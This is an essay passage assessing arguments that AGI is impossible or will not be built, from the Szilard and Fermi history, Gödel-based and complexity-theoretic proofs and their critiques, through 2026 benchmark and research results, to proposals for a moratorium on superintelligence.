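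Few people were trying to release atomic energy, either. Szilard couldn't interest the physicists he spoke to, and one of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Today many people are trying to build AGI, including some of the world's richest companies, so a simple idea is less likely to go unnoticed for years. But anyone who does find one can quickly get the money and computers to try it, whereas Szilard couldn't get £2,000.

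### Fermi's ten per cent

A later episode is closer to the decision people face about AGI, because the experts in it disagreed about a probability. In early 1939, before anyone had shown that fission releases neutrons, Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility secret from Germany. He asked Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

Rabi and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. He said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and could sustain a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

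Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought they should play down the possibility that a chain reaction would work, while Szilard thought they should assume it would and take precautions.

Writers on AI risk also tell this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, skips the five years between Szilard's idea in 1933 and this conversation. That makes it look as if Fermi was dismissing chain reactions in general, when he was guessing at an unmeasured property of a process discovered weeks earlier. It also describes Fermi as losing the argument over secrecy and doubting the chain reaction almost until his reactor ran. In Szilard's account, Fermi agreed to delay publication but changed his mind when Joliot-Curie's team published, and the head of the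 department then decided in favour of publishing. Fermi's student Anderson remembered him promising, well before the reactor, that they would be the first to make a chain reaction.

The same piece rightly warns against concluding that every remote possibility deserves attention if it could kill us, since 10 per cent is not remote. The possibility in this case was also cheap to check. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium, and once he and Zinn had assembled the equipment, they saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Nobody has a test like that for AGI, so people who give it a 10 per cent chance have to decide what to do without one.

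## Is there a good argument that AGI cannot or will not be built?

Unlike the AI100 panel, some people who think AGI is impossible have worked out their reasons in detail. They all have to deal with the fact that people already have general intelligence.

### The existence argument

Human brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, and no known law of physics limits that ability to brains. Russell asks how anyone could show that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms" does better than the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal. A data centre has neither limit, so it would be odd if the brain were the best that matter can do.

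Russell was defending the possibility of superintelligence. AGI only has to match people, and the brain already shows that matter can reach that level.

The argument leaves open whether people can build AGI. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, but after some seventy years of work nobody has built a fusion power station. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line "Possible in principle bakes no bread" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

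It also leaves open whether a digital computer would be enough. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, which for him had to be a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This principle would settle the question, but the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject it as a conjecture. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that simulating a brain this way would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and of the brain's surroundings too. It is hard to imagine anyone ever measuring that. But AI companies aren't trying to copy a brain particle by particle, so the objection counts against only one way of building AGI.

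### Gödel's theorem

The oldest mathematical case against AGI starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for arithmetic and never proves a contradiction. For any such system, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it would be proving something false. So a consistent system can't prove it, which makes the sentence true.

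The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) sets out the steps. Suppose a human mind is equivalent to some machine M. Then M has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove, but that a human can see is true. So the human can do something M can't, and the same goes for any other machine.

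The weak step is the claim that a human can see that the sentence is true. The sentence is true only if M is consistent. A human can prove that if M is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but M can prove that too. To go further, the human has to know that M is consistent, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that about a program as complicated as a mathematician's mind. People face the same problem with sentences about themselves. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can accept.

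Turing had dealt with the argument eleven years before Lucas published it. Discussing "the mathematical objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) accepted that every particular machine has limits but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, since a different one might have got the answer.

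*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses Gödel's trick more carefully to prove that no AI can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An AI is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human can prove the answer.

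The proof uses a new program built around the AI. This program takes as input another program and a record of the AI examining it. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "this always halts", the new program runs the input program and then gives a different output from it. Otherwise it stops at once. An accurate AI gives that verdict only to programs that always halt, so the new program always halts too, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this in a few lines. But the AI can never give the new program that verdict. If it did, someone could run the new program on a copy of itself and the record of that verdict, and its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

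This limit is real, but it doesn't rule out AGI. It doesn't apply to an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, as every human does, or to one that nobody assumes to be infallible. A second AI that trusted the first could also write out the human's proof, so the limit doesn't separate people from machines. Panigrahy and Sharan make clear that they aren't trying to show that human reasoning is beyond AI in general.

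### A world that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* reached a second edition in 2025, argue from the limits of mathematical models, without claiming that the mind is more than physical. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so a computer can reproduce what a system does only if someone can obtain an adequate model of it. They think nobody can do this for a complex system, meaning one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts. People and the societies they live in are systems of this kind.

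The formal part concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as taking many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly tosses a coin, and their money is multiplied by 1.5 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a gambler who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, the expected amount after 100 rounds is about £13,000, nearly all of it due to a lucky few, while the typical gambler has 52p.

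Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training reduces a system's average error on a sample of data, and the theory guarantees good results on new data only if they come from the same distribution as the sample, which they don't in a world that keeps changing. They conclude that no trained system will ever cope with the open-ended situations that people handle every day.

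That goes too far, because losing a guarantee of success doesn't make failure certain. People also learn from a limited past without any guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and say that this is what intelligence is. So at least one physical system does this without a complete model of the world, and they haven't shown why a machine would need one.

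William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the book's first edition shows at most that nobody currently has the mathematics to model complex systems. To prove AGI impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no such mathematics can exist. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they have no law of physics that rules it out, and no proof like the one that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, but this is weak evidence because such verdicts have a poor record.

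Rapaport also thinks they set the bar too high. They want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, when it only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. An AGI likewise only has to fall within the range of human ability, and people get by on very incomplete models of the world.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses formal methods to reach a milder conclusion. It argues that "general intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks and the resources allowed, and that a small change in the tasks can stop a system from qualifying. The same would be true of people, though, and the paper explicitly does not argue against progress in AI.

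### A proof about learning

Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger claim. They say they have proved mathematically that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable, meaning that as situations become more complex, the time and data required grow too fast for anyone to supply. They grant that the mind is a form of computation. They also give their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, much better conditions than any real engineer has, including error-free data on human behaviour and any learning method, even one not yet invented.

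In their set-up, each situation is a string of *n* ones and zeros, and certain behaviours count as human-like in that situation. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and behaviours, and has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance would. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 1%. The program's margin over chance can shrink as *n* grows, but it has to stay at least 1/*n*ᵈ, for some fixed *d*. Ingenia only needs a similarly small probability of finding such a program.

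The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a source of data and promises that either a short, fast program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this puzzle is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the data several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If one of them beat chance, the data would have to be predictable. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

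Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but goes wrong in a vast number of situations. Van Rooij and Guest stand by this in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they expect the sun to die before anyone creates AGI.

Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof requires a method that can learn from any source a computer can sample efficiently, including sources with thoroughly scrambled patterns. One example is a cryptographic hash function, a short program whose outputs look random to anyone who tries to learn it from examples. Human behaviour is only one such source, and it has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves and rarely pick one at random. The proof therefore needs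 evidence that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases, which van Rooij and colleagues assume without showing.

Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people. The same steps would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, or even to tell light pictures from dark ones. Neural networks have classified ImageNet photographs well since 2012.

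A defender could say that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour does include the worst cases. Guerzhoy is doubtful, because the complicated algorithms that people actually carry out mostly exist already as computer code, which a learning system could find in its training data. It's also trivially true that no system can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key, but nobody would count that as a failure to reach AGI.

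He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so that question remains open. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit alleged, also treats the proof as flawed.

### What the results of 2026 change

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines won't cope with sequences absent from their training material. They have good reason to distrust benchmarks as tests of this. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Models that scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on a replacement that used private code, although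 the new problems were also harder.

An unsolved problem is a better test, because there is no answer that could have leaked into the AI's training data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A computer has checked every step.

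So the prediction that machines could only rearrange answers people already have was wrong. This doesn't refute Lucas's argument itself, because Gödel's theorem never stopped machines from finding proofs that exist. But it is a major counterexample to the broader view, which some people took from his argument, that deep mathematics needs a human kind of insight. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a workplace, and that a human guided the work. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that proving theorems isn't the same as behaving like a person. That is true, but it also suggests that an AI could do a great deal of intellectual work without passing their test.

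OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the everyday research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that trained systems can't handle real workplaces at all. But the agents still failed to complete more than half of these tasks unaided, and success on tasks of a few hours is weak evidence that they could run a project for a year.

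Neither result is evidence about physical work, such as nursing or plumbing. AGI is about intellectual work, so it wouldn't need to do these jobs, but an economy without human workers would need them automated. This difference matters when comparing forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, which is probably harder to achieve.

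Erdil is one of the more cautious forecasters, but his median of 2040 still means even odds of full automation within about fourteen years. Someone who believes AGI will never be built has to put the chance near zero by any date, including 2040 and 2100. A long forecast supports at most the timing objection.

### Choosing not to build it

The philosopher Toby Ord also has doubts about the fastest timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that AI research involves much more than programming and simple experiments, and that there is a reasonable chance it still needs major breakthroughs that AI assistance can't provide. Even so, he wants a moratorium on superintelligence.

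He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because development restarts automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in place until someone makes a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't settled where to draw the line. It could be a limit on what systems can do, on how much they improve each year, or on how much computing power companies may devote to using AI for AI research. He argues on moral grounds that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe.

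Many others want something similar. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably. Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium" in the usual sense, since it only asked for adequate safety measures first. A few months later, British peer Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* urged the UK to take the lead.

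Opponents reply that no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence, and that a ban could drive research underground. *Superintelligence ban*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki that summarises these objections, recorded in March 2026 that no government had enacted one. Ord thinks the main obstacle to an international agreement is checking that everyone keeps to it, and that people give up on this too quickly. According to Wiblin, Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or matched cuts in computing power. He also expects agreement to become easier if progress is gradual, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire.

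Even a successful moratorium would not guarantee that AGI is never built. The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition, and Ord's version is harder to lift but not permanent. Both also concern superintelligence, so AGI might remain legal.

A ban on AGI itself would be hard to maintain for long. Suppose ten countries or companies could break it, each with an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year (the numbers are invented). The chance that all ten kept to it for 50 years would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. If inspections and penalties cut each one's yearly chance to 0.01%, the ban would have a 95% chance of lasting that long.

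To get from the first figure to the second, governments would have to decide which systems to forbid, pay for inspectors, persuade their rivals to accept them, and give up any profits and military advantages the forbidden systems might bring. They would be very unlikely to do this if they thought the danger was imaginary, so the possibility of a ban is no reason to ignore the risk.
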